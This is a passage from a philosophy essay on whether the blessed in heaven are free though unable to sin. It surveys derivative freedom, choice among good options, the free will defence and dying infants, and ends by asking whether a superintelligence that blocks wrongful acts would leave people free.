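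They can claim this only if it is impossible to give someone a perfect character and keep her free. Pereboom and Vicens describe a case that casts some doubt on this, although they are discussing hell. A woman is addicted to heroin and refuses to give it up. Her husband takes the drug away and commits her to therapy that cures her, after which she is free again to keep her job and her marriage or to abandon them. Pereboom and Vicens ask why God could not treat the damned similarly, by suspending their freedom, converting them and then restoring their freedom.

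The example shows that someone can change a person's desires against her will and leave her free afterwards. But the woman is free because she can now either stay with her husband or leave him. If the therapy had made it impossible for her to leave, we would be much less inclined to say that it had given her freedom back. The blessed are similarly unable to sin. Pawl and Timpe can therefore accept that God could cure people of their vices without their consent and leave them free, but deny that they would still be free if he made them unable to sin in the same way.

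Pereboom and Vicens also doubt that love has to come from a freely formed character. People love their parents and children without deciding to, and nobody thinks this love is less real. If they are right, God could give Jenny a perfect and entirely genuine love for him. Pawl and Timpe could agree and still say she would not love him freely, but they would then have to explain why freedom adds something important to a love that is already real.

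Pawl and Timpe's answer to the Pelagian charge must also be consistent with the proposals for filling the gap at death. If Sennett is right about permission, or Hartman about Jenny, God can complete a person's character in an instant and leave her free, provided she freely did something beforehand to invite it. Pawl and Timpe's claim would then apply only to people who had contributed nothing. That would include those who die as infants but not deathbed converts, because a single free act would be enough to exempt them.

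## The freedom that remains: inherited freedom and choice among good options

Suppose that Tammy reaches heaven with a good character, formed largely by her own choices. One day a man who once ruined her arrives too, and she greets him kindly because she has become someone who could not do otherwise. Sennett, Pawl and Timpe all think that she greets him freely, because her act inherits its freedom from the earlier choices that made her kind. Philosophers call this derivative freedom. Tammy may also still have decisions to make, such as whether to show him round herself or take him to meet her friends, and she would be free in the ordinary way when she made them.

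### The drunk driver

Matheson doubts that freedom can be inherited at all. He starts from a simple view of responsibility, on which people are responsible only for what they do freely, knowing whether it is right or wrong. Suppose Sally freely gets blind drunk, knowing that she might do something reckless, and then hits a child with her car. By then she has no real control and probably doesn't realise that she is doing wrong, so the simple view implies that she is not to blame. Almost everybody would say that she is. Philosophers therefore use what they call tracing, which traces her responsibility back to her choice to drink, when she could foresee roughly what might happen.

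Sennett uses tracing to argue that people can act freely even when they can no longer act otherwise. A man who has become rude by habit may no longer be able to help it, but he is still to blame for his rudeness because he formed the habit through free choices. Sennett adds the usual assumption that people are responsible only for what they do freely. It follows that the man acts freely when he is rude, and that Tammy acts freely when she is kind.

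Matheson thinks that responsibility can pass from an earlier act to a later one but that freedom cannot. We trace Sally's blame back to her drinking because she was not in control when she hit the child. If she had been free then, we could blame her for the crash itself without mentioning the drinking. Calling the crash "derivatively free" only gives a strange name to something she did not do freely.

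Someone might reply that the blessed, unlike Sally, still have choices, such as whether to sing or dance. Matheson answers that Sally may have had choices too, since she could perhaps have driven faster and hurt the child more. She lacked control because she could not switch from a bad course to a good one, and the blessed likewise cannot switch from a good course to a bad one.

This comparison is weaker than it looks, because Sally presumably did not want to hit anyone and the drink stopped her from doing what she wanted, whereas nothing stops Tammy from doing what she wants. Luther seems a better comparison for Tammy, since he said that he could not take back his teachings and still seems to have acted freely. Matheson suspects that Luther seems free only because he could have done otherwise. People often say "I can't" to show how strongly they feel, as a vegetarian may say that she can't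 eat meat. This may explain Luther's words, but it is a less convincing account of Pawl and Timpe's claim that they could not torture a child for a nickel, which they mean literally.

### Two kinds of control

In *Heavenly freedom, derivative freedom, and the value of free choices*, Kittle also rejects derivative freedom but finds Matheson's argument against it inconclusive. He gives the idea the best defence he can before arguing against it.

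The defence distinguishes two kinds of control. A person has choice-based control over an action when it is up to her whether to do it. She has implementation control when she successfully uses her abilities to carry out an aim she already has. Kittle imagines a woman called Suzy, who has trained herself to help anyone in trouble. When an old man falls over, she rushes to him without deciding to. It is no longer up to her whether she helps, but she needs good control over what she does to help him. Drunken Sally had neither kind of control. The blessed have implementation control, and they use it to carry out aims they chose on earth. A defender of derivative freedom could therefore call the blessed free and Sally unfree.

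Kittle then changes the story so that Sally falls asleep at the wheel and the car rolls on for thirty seconds before it hits the child. She is not doing anything at that moment, freely or otherwise, but she is still to blame. So a theory of inherited responsibility has to work even when the person is not acting freely at the time. Such a theory will also explain why Tammy deserves credit for her kindness, without adding that her kindness is free. This seems to be a good answer to Sennett, who inferred that an act is free if the person is responsible for it.

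Kittle also argues that implementation control is not enough for free will. In one example, Robyn is terrified of rabbits, though she did nothing to acquire the fear and has repeatedly tried to lose it. When she sees a rabbit, she turns, judges the ground accurately and is sprinting within seconds. She has perfect control over her running, yet hardly anyone would hold her responsible for running away.

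Defenders of derivative freedom can reply that they never thought implementation control was enough. They call Suzy free because she chose her aim, and Robyn did not choose hers. But then the difference between them depends entirely on a choice Suzy made years ago. Kittle gives the example of David, who lied to a friend in November 2010. David is still responsible for the lie, but he no longer controls it. Similarly, Suzy's past choice can make her responsible now without giving her control now.

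One could answer that Suzy's rescue is free because of her history, just as a banknote is genuine because of who printed it, even if a perfect forgery looks exactly the same. But suppose a hypnotist had given her the same character last week. She would have rushed to the old man just as quickly and skilfully. She deserves more credit because of her actual history, but that history gives her no power over what she is doing that the hypnotised Suzy would lack. Sennett's contrast between Luther and the citizens of *Brave New World* may therefore show that history affects responsibility without showing that it affects freedom.

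Kittle admits that he has not refuted derivative freedom. He thinks its defenders need to explain what it is and give a reason to believe in it, beyond wanting to say that the blessed freely refrain from sinning. Aquinas's broad sense of freedom would let them say that, because Suzy's rescue comes from her own will. But the hypnotised Suzy's rescue would also come from her own will, and on this view Suzy's past choices would make no difference.

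### Changing one's mind

Matheson's other argument is about the value of freedom, so it would be a problem for Sennett, Pawl and Timpe even if freedom could be inherited. He says the freedom to do right or wrong is valuable only because it lets people make up their own minds about what to do and who to be, and that this is worth having only if they can change their minds later. Someone with a fixed character can no longer change her mind about whether to do good or evil.

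He supports this with two political examples. Nobody is free to sell herself into slavery, and one reason a slave contract seems bad is that the person who signs it can never change her mind. Democracy lets people choose a government and later choose a different one. If voting for a party meant losing the right to vote at the next election, the freedom to vote for it would lose whatever value it seemed to have.

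If Matheson is right, the blessed lose the freedom to sin when their characters become fixed, and the earlier choices that formed those characters lose their value too. So the blessed have never had the valuable kind of freedom, which is strange if heaven is the greatest possible place. The damned have never had it either, if their characters have become fixed in evil. Since everyone's character eventually becomes fixed on this account, nobody ever has a freedom valuable enough for the free will defence to work.

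Kittle thinks that neither example supports such a strong conclusion. A renewable one-year slave contract would let the slave reconsider every year, but it would still be terrible. For democracy, he compares people who have no say in who governs them with people who may elect a government once, for life. Regular elections would be better than either, but the second group is still better off than the first, so their choice is worth something even though they can never reverse it.

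A more modest claim is that a choice is always worth more, other things being equal, if the person can reverse it. Kittle points out that this would not be enough for Matheson, because a less valuable freedom is still valuable. Kittle also thinks the claim is false. Suppose there are wasps in your office and you have one chance to let them out of the window. Your choice would not be any better if you could also let them back in. Being unable to reverse a choice can even add to its value. Someone who donates a kidney to a relative does something especially generous because she can't have it back, and a donor who could reclaim it at any time would be giving much less.

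Kittle suggests that being able to change one's mind is useful in these cases because it protects people from harm. Voters, for example, want another election so they can remove a government that turns out to be corrupt or incompetent. Heaven has no such dangers, so the blessed don't need the protection.

These examples do not quite match the blessed, though. The kidney donor cannot undo what she did, but she can still regret it, whereas Tammy cannot even come to think that she would have been better off cruel. Matheson could say that Tammy's loss is much deeper, because she has lost the power to reconsider and not just the power to reverse a result. But it is hard to see why she should want that power if her present view is right. Most people do not want to be able to reconsider whether slavery was wrong. The power to reconsider is mainly valuable to people who may be mistaken, and on the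 traditional view the blessed are not. It would be very valuable to the damned, so this reply to Matheson makes it harder to explain why God would let anyone's character become fixed in evil.

### The choices that are left

Kittle himself holds that free will consists in having a choice. On this view, the earthly choices of the blessed help explain why they are in heaven, and can also explain why they are unable to sin and deserve some credit for not sinning. In 1864, Daniel Whedon similarly described people whose own choices give them a "self-superinduced necessity" of acting well or badly. But Kittle accepts that the blessed do not freely avoid sin and are free only where they still have a choice. This brings him close to Ockham, who denied that the blessed are free to love or hate God.

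How much freedom the blessed have therefore depends on what is left for them to choose. On Sennett's account, nothing is left, because their characters determine everything they do. Pawl and Timpe disagree. In their example, a perfect character stops the blessed from drop-kicking the apostles, but it need not determine whether they play the harp or sing in the choir.

Kittle collects some suggestions about choices that might matter more. The philosopher W. S. Anglin thinks that the blessed might be able to forget things, since moral perfection does not require a perfect memory. A mathematician could then enjoy proving the same theorem again, and the beauty of the proof might put her in touch with God each time. Swinburne points out that the blessed will have greater knowledge and new abilities, which give them more to choose from. He expects them to spend their time mainly worshipping God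 together. They could choose how to worship, though not whether to, and the mathematician might worship by proving a theorem or helping others see why it is beautiful.

Pawl and Timpe want some of these choices to be moral ones. One of the blessed might choose whether to pray for all her descendants, for all her godchildren or for one good friend. None of these would be wrong, so she is not significantly free in Plantinga's sense. Pawl and Timpe reply that his definition leaves out choices that plainly matter morally. They imagine that Satan has become too wicked to do anything good and is deciding whether to cover Teresa's children in boils, have demons tear her apart or torture her to death himself. He has no right option, so by Plantinga's definition he is not significantly free, but his choice is clearly not morally trivial.

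They therefore define a wider notion, morally relevant freedom, which a person has when she is free to choose between at least two options, one of which is better than the other. This includes the freedom to choose whether to do more than duty requires, which philosophers call supererogation. For example, someone who gives away everything she owns may be a better person for it, though she would not have been a bad person if she had kept some of her money.

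In their 2013 reply to Cowan, Pawl and Timpe say that the blessed would still be free without any morally relevant options. They explain that they offer their account of choice among good options because many people want freedom in heaven to be significant.

### Whether the perfect can improve

If supererogatory acts make people better, it is hard to see how the blessed, who are already perfect, could gain from them. Pawl and Timpe answer with Aristotle's idea that a virtue is a mean between two faults, as temperance lies between gluttony and a lack of interest in pleasure. Someone who has reached the mean cannot get nearer to it, but she can hold on to it more firmly, perhaps without limit. They add that if we think of her as holding on to the good, she will forever come closer to God, who is goodness itself.

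Cowan (2011), in *Compatibilism and the Sinlessness of the Redeemed in Heaven*, thinks this addition ruins the account. All the blessed long to be as close to God as possible. If better acts bring them closer, none of them could bear to do anything less, so they have no real choice between better acts and merely good ones. They may even have a duty to come closer to God, which would mean the better acts are not supererogatory. They can still choose between equally good acts, but Cowan thinks such choices have no moral importance. Adapting a remark by the philosopher Edward Wierenga, he says the blessed would then be free only when it doesn't matter what they do.

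Pawl and Timpe reply by giving up the idea that the blessed come ever closer to God. They say that they included it because it was a "nice" image and that nothing in their theory depends on it. If holding more firmly to virtue does not bring anyone closer to God, the blessed lose the motive that Cowan thought they could not resist. In *God, Heavenly Freedom, and Evil*, Cowan maintains that his criticisms still stand.

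The reply removes one motive for always doing the better thing, but the blessed may have others. On earth, we let people do less than the best mainly because doing the best often requires sacrifice. We don't blame a father for not giving all his money to charity, because he and his children need some of it. The blessed need nothing, so it is hard to see what would keep a perfectly loving woman in heaven from doing the kinder of two acts. If she didn't do it, and had no reason not to, she would seem slightly less than perfect.

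Cases with no best option might support Pawl and Timpe better. Perhaps for every kindness a person in heaven could do, there is a greater one. She would then have to choose something less than the best, and nobody could fault her for it. Cowan considers a related case, in which she must decide whether to do the good act that occurs to her or look for a better one. He answers that she would have to keep looking if she had good reason to expect a better one, and that otherwise the options are equal as far as she knows. But if there were always a better one, this rule would keep her looking forever, and she would never help anybody. It is unclear whether heaven contains any such choices.

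### Brown's amendment

Brown (2015), in *Making the Best Even Better*, accepts most of Pawl and Timpe's account but raises three objections to it, drawing on Catholic teaching and Aquinas. One concerns baptised children who die before they are old enough to reason. In Catholic teaching, they go to heaven without passing through purgatory. They never formed their own characters, so on Pawl and Timpe's account they could not be both free and unable to sin. Brown finds this unacceptable because he thinks people in heaven are perfect persons, who must be able to use their understanding and will.

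This objection also applies to Sennett. Kittle can avoid it, because a child who can choose between the harp and the choir is free in that choice whatever her past. But he cannot say that she deserves any credit for not sinning.

Brown also denies that the blessed can grow closer to God. He imagines that Sarah becomes a nun, devotes her life to the poor and dies with a great love for God. Samantha loves God too but holds back, thinking that she will have plenty of time in eternity to grow closer to him. If good choices in heaven could bring her closer to God, she might eventually overtake Sarah, and the difference between their lives on earth would cease to matter. Brown adds that the degrees of happiness in Catholic teaching depend on merit, which several Catholic theologians think nobody can earn after death. Finally, Aquinas thinks that people who see God share in his timeless life, so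 their vision of him can never change.

Pawl and Timpe had already given up the claim that the blessed grow closer to God, and Brown grants that they may not have considered it essential. But they still have to explain how someone in heaven could keep becoming better without coming closer to the source of all goodness. The point about merit also adds to the doubts about their use of purgatory, because Brown describes a Catholic view on which souls there merely accept the suffering that removes their faults.

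His remaining objection follows from these claims. If morally relevant choices would improve the blessed and so bring them closer to God, and the blessed cannot come any closer to God, then they make no morally relevant choices. Pawl and Timpe would then have no answer to the complaint that freedom in heaven lacks moral weight.

Brown's solution is to count more choices as weighty. He imagines that Jane can give some money to the sick, to the poor or partly to each. She judges these options equally good and gives the money to the sick because she feels a particular calling to help them. Her choice is not morally relevant, since no option is better than another, but Brown thinks it surely has moral weight. He calls such choices morally grave. A free choice is morally grave if it is morally excellent or vicious and forms, causes or expresses the person's character.

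Brown thinks all the blessed make such choices, including those who died as babies. He can say this because he follows Aquinas in distinguishing essential from accidental happiness in heaven. Essential happiness is the vision of God, which satisfies every desire and never changes. Accidental happiness includes having a body again and enjoying the company of friends, and it allows one event to follow another. One of the blessed might decide to travel to Mars, for instance. Brown thinks every such decision expresses a perfect character and is therefore morally grave.

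This probably does not give weight to the free part of the choice. Jane's gift is admirable because she is generous, but her character had already settled that she would give the money to someone in need. She was free only to decide who would get it, and she judged that it made no moral difference whether she chose the sick or the poor. The trip to Mars is an even clearer case. It may express a perfect character in the sense that nothing about it is selfish, but staying at home would also express a perfect character in that sense.

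### Credit, authorship and variety

The blessed can inherit credit for not sinning, in proportion to their part in forming their characters. Tammy deserves more of it than Jenny, and someone who died as a baby deserves none. But people can also inherit credit when something outside them keeps them from doing wrong. Ulysses and Harclay's blessed deserve some credit for staying where they are, because being held back was their own idea. Tammy seems better off than Ulysses because she wholeheartedly wants to be kind, while he still wanted to go to the Sirens. But people can want something wholeheartedly without having chosen to want it, so this advantage does not depend on her past choices.

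On Sennett's account, the blessed formed their own characters, but they may also want a say in what they do next. Tammy makes no undetermined choices after she arrives, so unless something else in heaven is left open, everything she will ever do there is already settled.

Pawl and Timpe, Kittle and Brown all leave the blessed something to decide, even if none of their options is morally better than the others. Cowan is too quick to say that such choices don't matter. A woman who would be equally good as a midwife or a violin maker has no moral reason to prefer either, but her choice will shape her days, her friendships and what she notices. Two perfectly good people can lead very different lives. If the blessed can choose what to study, whom to get to know and how to worship, they still decide what their lives will be like, even though they no longer decide whether to be good. A child who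 died too young to form her own character could make these choices too.

Eternity makes these choices less important, however. Choosing midwifery matters partly because the woman will probably never make violins. In heaven she could do both for as long as she liked, so she would only be choosing which to do first. If all the choices of the blessed were like this, their freedom would give them little more than variety. As with the kidney, a choice may matter more when it cannot be undone. Tammy can take up the harp at any time, but she can welcome the man who ruined her only once. Her character guarantees that she will be kind to him, but it need not determine what she says.

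## Why an earthly life was needed first

If Tammy can be good, happy and at least partly free in heaven, why did God not put her there to begin with? That would have spared her a life in which a man ruined her, and the man would never have had the chance to do it.

### Mackie's and Martin's objections

The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued in 1955 that an all-powerful and perfectly good God could and would have made free people who always choose to do right. He reasoned that most people choose well some of the time, and that it is not contradictory for someone to do so every time. Since people often choose badly, Mackie concluded that no such God exists.

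Cowan (2021) summarises this argument and Plantinga's reply. Plantinga says that perhaps every free person God could have created would have done wrong at least once, whatever world God put her in. If so, God could not have made the people Mackie describes. Plantinga calls this condition transworld depravity, and he only needs to show that it is possible.

Belief in heaven gives the critic a better argument than Mackie's, because it starts from something Christians already accept, while Mackie had only a possibility. In a 1997 essay that Pawl and Timpe quote, Michael Martin says that if God could make a world that has free will and includes heaven, it is hard to see why he did not make a world with free will that is heavenly throughout. Transworld depravity doesn't answer this argument, because a woman who would steal at least once in any ordinary life would never steal in a life that began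 with her unable to steal.

Pawl and Timpe sharpen the objection. They imagine the moment after the Last Judgement, when the saved are all in heaven and the damned, if there are any, are in hell. They ask why God could not have created the world starting at that moment. Such a world would have no history of cruelty, and it would apparently still contain free people.

### A world that begins in heaven

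Some things can be part of a world only if something else came before them. Not even God could create a couple whose first day of existence was their golden wedding anniversary. He could create two people with grey hair, worn rings and apparent memories of a honeymoon, but they would not have been married for fifty years.

Pawl and Timpe think that freedom in heaven depends on a character that the person freely formed beforehand. If God created people already in heaven, they would be exactly like the blessed, but they would not be free, because God would have settled their characters.

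Sennett similarly argues that God can guarantee goodness in heaven only by not guaranteeing it on earth. In a passage Cushing quotes in *Evil, Freedom and Heaven*, he suggests that a segment of a world's history has the good of freedom if it contains either undetermined free acts or acts that come from a freely formed character. Heaven has acts of the second kind. Since these depend on earlier undetermined acts, heaven can only be a later segment of a world in which evil was once possible.

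Cushing tests Sennett's view by imagining two women who arrive in heaven at the same moment with identical characters. Eartha formed her character on earth, but God has just created Celeste, with the same apparent memories. Both adore God for the same reasons. On Sennett's view, Eartha adores God freely and Celeste does not, though nobody could tell them apart even by examining every particle in them. Cushing finds this very hard to believe.

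It is not a serious problem in itself that nobody could tell the women apart, since nobody could tell the newly created couple from a real one either. Cushing accepts that some facts about people, such as who is really his sister, depend on their history. But he imagines a faulty *Star Trek* transporter making a duplicate of her, and he thinks that if the duplicate survived and his sister did not, the duplicate would act just as freely as his sister would have.

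He may be right about freedom, but the example works less well for credit. If his sister once nursed a dying friend, the duplicate would remember doing so and might feel proud, but she would be taking credit for what somebody else did. Similarly, Eartha helped to make herself good and Celeste did not. Sennett could therefore say that God wanted people to have a part in their own goodness. The case for an earthly life would then depend on the value of that achievement, whether or not it makes anyone freer in heaven.

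### Free people with only good options

Pawl and Timpe face a difficulty here that Sennett avoids, because they hold that the blessed still make some undetermined choices, such as whether to sing or play the harp. People in a world that began in heaven could make the same choices, so they would not be wholly unfree. At most, they would lack freedom in avoiding sin.

Cowan uses this point against the free will defence, even though he is a compatibilist. He takes it from the philosopher Peter Geach, who thought God could have given people free choice among good alternatives only. Cowan suggests that Geach may have had in mind people who never think of evil, and objects that anyone who knows what is right must also know what is wrong. In Cowan's version, God makes people who understand what a wrong act is but find the thought of doing one repugnant. They never want to do wrong, and they make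 undetermined choices among good options. Cowan calls this Good Oriented Libertarian Freedom, or GOLF.

Transworld depravity would not stop God from making people with GOLF, since they would have no wrong options. Plantinga says that creatures capable of moral good must be capable of moral evil, but Cowan finds no argument for this in Plantinga's work. People with GOLF could have the morally relevant freedom that Pawl and Timpe claim for the blessed. If that freedom is as substantial as Pawl and Timpe say, God apparently had no need to give anyone more.

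Cowan says an argument by A. A. Howsepian might show otherwise. Howsepian thinks nobody can refrain from an act she knows is impossible for her. So if two women give money to the poor and only one could have stolen it, that woman does two good things, giving the money and refraining from theft, while the other does only one. Cowan replies that most Christians believe Jesus was unable to sin, so on this view they would have to say he fell short of the highest goodness. Counting good acts this way is also doubtful, because a man who could poison his neighbours is no better for each day he doesn't.

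Pawl and Timpe have a better answer. They can admit that people with GOLF would be free to choose among good options, but say that these people would have played no part in becoming good. The good that is supposed to justify evil is then self-formation rather than free will, and it is harder to claim that self-formation is worth every murder than to claim that free will is.

### Freedom for a span of time

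Pawl and Timpe admit that the blessed lack significant freedom, but argue that this does not undermine the free will defence. The defence requires only that people have significant freedom for some span of time, not at every time, so that this freedom can be the good for which God permits evil. Similarly, a medical school may have good reason to make students sit a hard exam once, but no reason to make them sit it every year for the rest of their lives. Pawl and Timpe say the same about the theory that God permits evil because people develop their souls by living with it, since in heaven their souls are already made.

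Sennett asks how God could withhold from heaven a good that was worth so much evil on earth. One possible answer is that the good lies in helping to form one's own character, which the blessed have already done.

The argument leaves open how long an earthly life has to be. One afternoon with a single real choice between right and wrong would count, and Hartman thinks that Jenny's deathbed repentance may be enough to give her some responsibility for a perfect character. A defender can say that most characters take years to form, and that people are more responsible for what they become if they make more of the choices themselves. This is probably enough to answer Mackie, since Plantinga needs only a possible reason for evil. It would take much more to explain why people actually have decades in which to hurt one another.

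Cushing also doubts that earthly life had to include any evil. Sennett's view resembles Kane's account of self-forming choices. In one of Kane's examples, a businesswoman on her way to a meeting sees someone who needs help. She strongly wants both to stop and to get to the meeting, and nothing determines which she will do. Cushing argues that such a choice can turn out badly only if there is already something bad in the person. When she makes her first self-forming choice, she cannot have put it there herself, so her creator must be to blame. God could instead have given people desires that never led to wrongdoing.

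This is too quick, because people could do wrong even if God had given them no bad desires. Wanting to get to a meeting is innocent, but acting on that desire when somebody needs help would be wrong. But God could also have made the desire to help strong enough to always outweigh the desire to get to the meeting, which is roughly what Cowan has in mind. Whether God had a good reason not to do so depends, again, on the value of letting people form themselves.

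### Cowan's compatibilist alternative

On a compatibilist view, people don't need an earthly life to be free in heaven. If God had given Adam and Eve perfectly holy characters from the start, they could not have sinned. Cowan thinks they would still have been responsible for their choices, and he finds it completely mystifying that anyone would disagree.

Cowan's model is God, whose character also rules out sin. Anselm would answer that nobody gave God his character, whereas a creature who received hers from her creator would not be the source of her actions. Cowan replies that God had no choice about his character either. This is true, but the citizens in Huxley's *Brave New World* seem unfree because somebody else chose their characters, and nobody chose God's.

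Timpe and Cowan both accept that a perfect being can be free without being able to sin, but they disagree about whether a creature could have been like that from the beginning. Timpe (2018) agrees with the theologian Jesse Couenhoven's argument that people who praise the sinlessness of Christ and the saints have reason to think that perfect freedom involves certain kinds of necessity. Timpe does not think this is a reason to give up a libertarian view of God's freedom.

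If Cowan is right, God had no need to permit evil for the sake of freedom. Pawl and Timpe had objected that compatibilism therefore ruins the free will defence. Cowan answers that the defence, unlike a theodicy, only has to describe a possible reason for evil, not God's actual one. A compatibilist who believes that libertarianism is false can still say that, for all we know, it might be true. In that case, the defence shows that, for all we know, God and evil might both exist.

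Cowan also argues that nobody should want to use free will as a theodicy if that means claiming it is valuable enough in itself to justify evil. He imagines watching from his porch as his ten-year-old son picks up a large stone to smash a friend's head. He could stop the boy in time but lets him kill the friend, and explains afterwards that free will is a great good. Everybody, Cowan says, would think he was crazy. A referee objected that the proper comparison is between all the evil in the world and the value of free will in general. Cowan answered that if free will can't justify one such killing, it can't justify millions.

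Even if the father should run to stop the boy, it does not quite follow that God should always intervene. Stopping the boy once would take away very little of his freedom, but stopping every wrong act he ever attempted would take away a great deal. Still, the example makes it hard to believe that free will is worth any amount of suffering.

In their 2013 reply, Pawl and Timpe agree that free will alone is not valuable enough to justify evil, but complain that Cowan misquoted them. They had written only that it is possible that free will, together with other goods that require it, justifies evil. They also insist that Cowan cannot solve the puzzle of heaven with compatibilism and then use the free will defence, because his solution requires compatibilism to be true and he admits that the defence works only if creatures have libertarian freedom.

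Their objection seems right, even if Cowan is unsure which view is true. A lawyer may argue that her client was not at the scene, and that if he was, he acted in self-defence. Each argument covers a different case, and either would clear him. Cowan's two arguments also cover different cases, but he has two problems to solve in each. If compatibilism is true, he can explain heaven but cannot use the free will defence, and if libertarianism is true, he can use the defence but has not explained heaven.

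Cowan also answers the problem of evil by suggesting that God may want goods that cannot exist without wrongdoing. He mentions courage and mercy, and one might add forgiveness, which requires a wrong to forgive. God could have made free people who never do wrong, but not if he also wanted these goods. Pawl and Timpe reply that free will is by far the most common candidate for the greater good, so giving it up makes the problem of evil harder. Its popularity does not show that it is the best candidate. But on Cowan's view God settles exactly what everybody does, so he could presumably have got some forgiveness from a world with only minor wrongs, such as forgetting a friend's birthday. Cowan would have to say that the goods God wanted required the wrongs that people have actually done.

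### Causing evil and permitting it

A compatibilist who thinks that God determines everything also seems to make God the author of sin. Cowan replies that most libertarians face the same problem, because they too believe that God knows in advance what people will do, keeps them alive while they do it, and could stop them. He cites the philosopher Paul Helm, who says that even for libertarians God created Hitler knowing that Auschwitz would follow. Cowan sees no morally significant difference between God permitting this for the sake of a greater good, as libertarians say, and causing it for the same reason, as compatibilists say.

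Many people would see a moral difference between allowing a wrong and causing someone to want to commit it. We may forgive police who let a burglary go ahead so that they can catch the whole gang, but we probably would not forgive them for turning an honest man into a burglar for the same purpose, even if he broke into the house because he wanted to. Cowan could reply that God, unlike the police, might have the right to shape people's character. But he leaves for another occasion whether causing people to sin would make God blameworthy, so at most his comparison shows that his opponents have the same problem. It doesn't apply to open theists such as Oord, who deny that God foreknows people's free choices.

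Walls (2015), in *Pharaoh's Magicians Foiled Again*, argues against Cowan and Greg Welty that Christians should not be compatibilists. Cowan and Welty had offered examples to show that compatibilism does not have the bad moral consequences Walls attributes to it. Walls replies that these examples are not convincing cases of determinism and make moral sense only because they tacitly rely on libertarian freedom. Pawl and Timpe are content to suppose that Cowan is right about causing and permitting, since they think he would still have lost the free will defence. Cowan maintains in *God, Heavenly Freedom, and Evil* that they have not undermined his compatibilist solution.

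### Infants

The world that begins in heaven is imaginary, but many Christians believe that some real people have lived much like that. A baby who dies at two days old and goes to heaven has never chosen between right and wrong, so she has had no more part in forming her character than Celeste has.

Brown raised the case of baptised infants against Pawl and Timpe, and Cushing makes it central to a general argument against the free will defence. He calls such children "Little Angel Automatons", because on Sennett's account they would do everything in heaven without freedom. He describes Sanne, a baby born with a disease that made her skin come off when anyone touched her, who died after months of pain. If Sennett is right, Sanne will never have the good that is supposed to make the evils of earth worthwhile. Millions of others will be in the same position, and many more if embryos count, since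 perhaps half of all conceptions end in miscarriage.

Cushing considers several ways to avoid this problem. One is to say that everyone makes a self-forming choice before dying, but this is absurd for a newborn, let alone an embryo. Another is to say that nobody is a person until she makes such a choice, but then dead babies have no afterlife, which he thinks most believers would refuse to accept. A third is to say that the infants do not mind, because they are as happy as everyone else and never notice what they lack.

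Cushing argues that the last suggestion makes freedom valuable to nobody. God would have used people as pawns, putting them through every evil on earth for a good that none of them can feel. But something can be good for a person without affecting how she feels. Most people want their friends to be loyal, and would not be satisfied with friends who betrayed them without their ever finding out. If forming one's own character is good in this way, people who have done so do benefit. The infants still miss out, though, and they did nothing to deserve it.

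Pawl and Timpe can say that the infants are not automatons, since they can choose between the harp and the choir. This makes the infants' position in heaven much better but an earthly life harder to justify. If Sanne can have a good and free life in heaven without first forming her character, so could everyone else.

### The tin shed

Cushing calls this the problem of the Apparent Pointlessness of Earth. Heaven lasts forever, so the share of a person's existence spent on earth is effectively zero. If heaven has every good that earth has and many more, it seems that God should have created heaven alone. Cushing compares creating both to building a slightly smaller Taj Mahal with a tin shed on the side.

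The shortness of earthly life proves less than Cushing suggests. A wedding takes an hour and can still make a difference to the next fifty years. If earthly life is negligible because it is short, the evils in it are presumably negligible too, and God would have less to justify. Cushing can fairly answer that even a small evil needs a reason if God could have avoided it without losing anything.

Sennett would say that earthly life is where people form the character they have in heaven. People who die in infancy are a problem for this view because they are in heaven without having formed that character on earth. Either they lack something important, or earthly life was not needed to form it.

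Children who die might grow up in purgatory and form their characters there by their own choices, which would make them as free as anyone else. But Cushing points out that God could then have started everybody in purgatory. If no one can do evil there, people can form their characters freely without any risk of evil, and the free will defence fails. If people can do evil there, purgatory is just like earth except that nobody dies, and earth is unnecessary.

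Even if people did not need an earthly life, evil might still be necessary. If people must be able to do wrong while they form their characters, starting them in purgatory would move the wrongdoing there. But nobody could be murdered in a place where nobody can die, so Cushing could reasonably ask why God did not start people there. Defenders who rely on purgatory, as Pawl and Timpe do, need to explain why people should begin forming their characters on earth if they can finish somewhere safer.

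### What each side has to accept

Sennett has to accept that two people who are alike in every present respect can differ in whether they are free, and that children who die in infancy will never be free in heaven. He can avoid the second result by saying that these children go to purgatory, but then he has to explain why anyone needs an earthly life. Pawl and Timpe can allow the infants some freedom in heaven, so they have to say that a person's part in making herself good is worth the evil it makes possible, even though infants can enjoy heaven without having played that part.

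Cowan can say that Sanne and Tammy are equally free. But he must also accept that God determined the man who ruined Tammy to do it, and he has to find a good other than freedom that could justify this.

Cushing concludes that believers must give up one of three things: freedom in heaven, a heaven without evil, or the use of free will to explain why God permits evil. He thinks they should give up the last and look for another explanation, because heaven is too important to their religion. But they could keep all three if they accepted that some of the blessed are less free than others through no fault of their own. The Catholic teaching that there are degrees of happiness in heaven doesn't support this, because those degrees are supposed to reflect merit, and Sanne never had the chance to earn any.

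## A superintelligence that blocks wrongful acts

Most people who believe in heaven think that the blessed are free even though they have lost the power to do wrong. If people can be free without that power in heaven, perhaps they could also be free without it on earth. Suppose a superintelligence made it impossible for anyone to commit murder. Many people would say that it had taken away our freedom, but someone who believes in the traditional heaven can't simply assume this.

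### The argument from heaven

The reasoning has four steps:

1. The blessed cannot sin.
2. The blessed are free.
3. So being unable to do wrong does not by itself destroy freedom.
4. So a machine that makes wrongdoing impossible need not destroy the freedom of the people who live under it.

The third step follows from the first two, because if being unable to do wrong were enough to make people unfree, the blessed would be unfree. But this holds only if "free" keeps the same meaning throughout. Kittle thinks that the blessed are free to choose between the harp and the choir but do not freely avoid sin. Someone who agrees with him can conclude only that people who cannot do wrong may still be free in other matters. That conclusion is true but weak, since even a prisoner is free in some matters, such as which book to read.

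The freedom of the blessed, who cannot sin, does not by itself show that people would be free under a machine that blocks wrongful acts. A monk who gives away his money and a man who is robbed both end up penniless. The monk has suffered no wrong, but that does not show that robbery is harmless. Similarly, a machine might take away the power to do wrong in a way that destroys freedom, even if the blessed lost it in a way that did not. The argument needs the further premise that the machine would leave intact whatever makes the blessed free. For Sennett this is a character they formed themselves, and for Noia it is their consent to seeing God, but a machine that blocks wrongful acts provides neither.

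The argument only requires that a person could be free and unable to do wrong, so it doesn't depend on heaven existing. Someone who doesn't believe in heaven still needs a reason to think such a person is possible, and Augustine's authority won't give her one. Ordinary examples are more useful, such as Pawl and Timpe's case of someone who is unable to torture a child for a nickel. But these examples concern only a few terrible acts, and she could reply that someone who couldn't do any wrong would have lost much more freedom.

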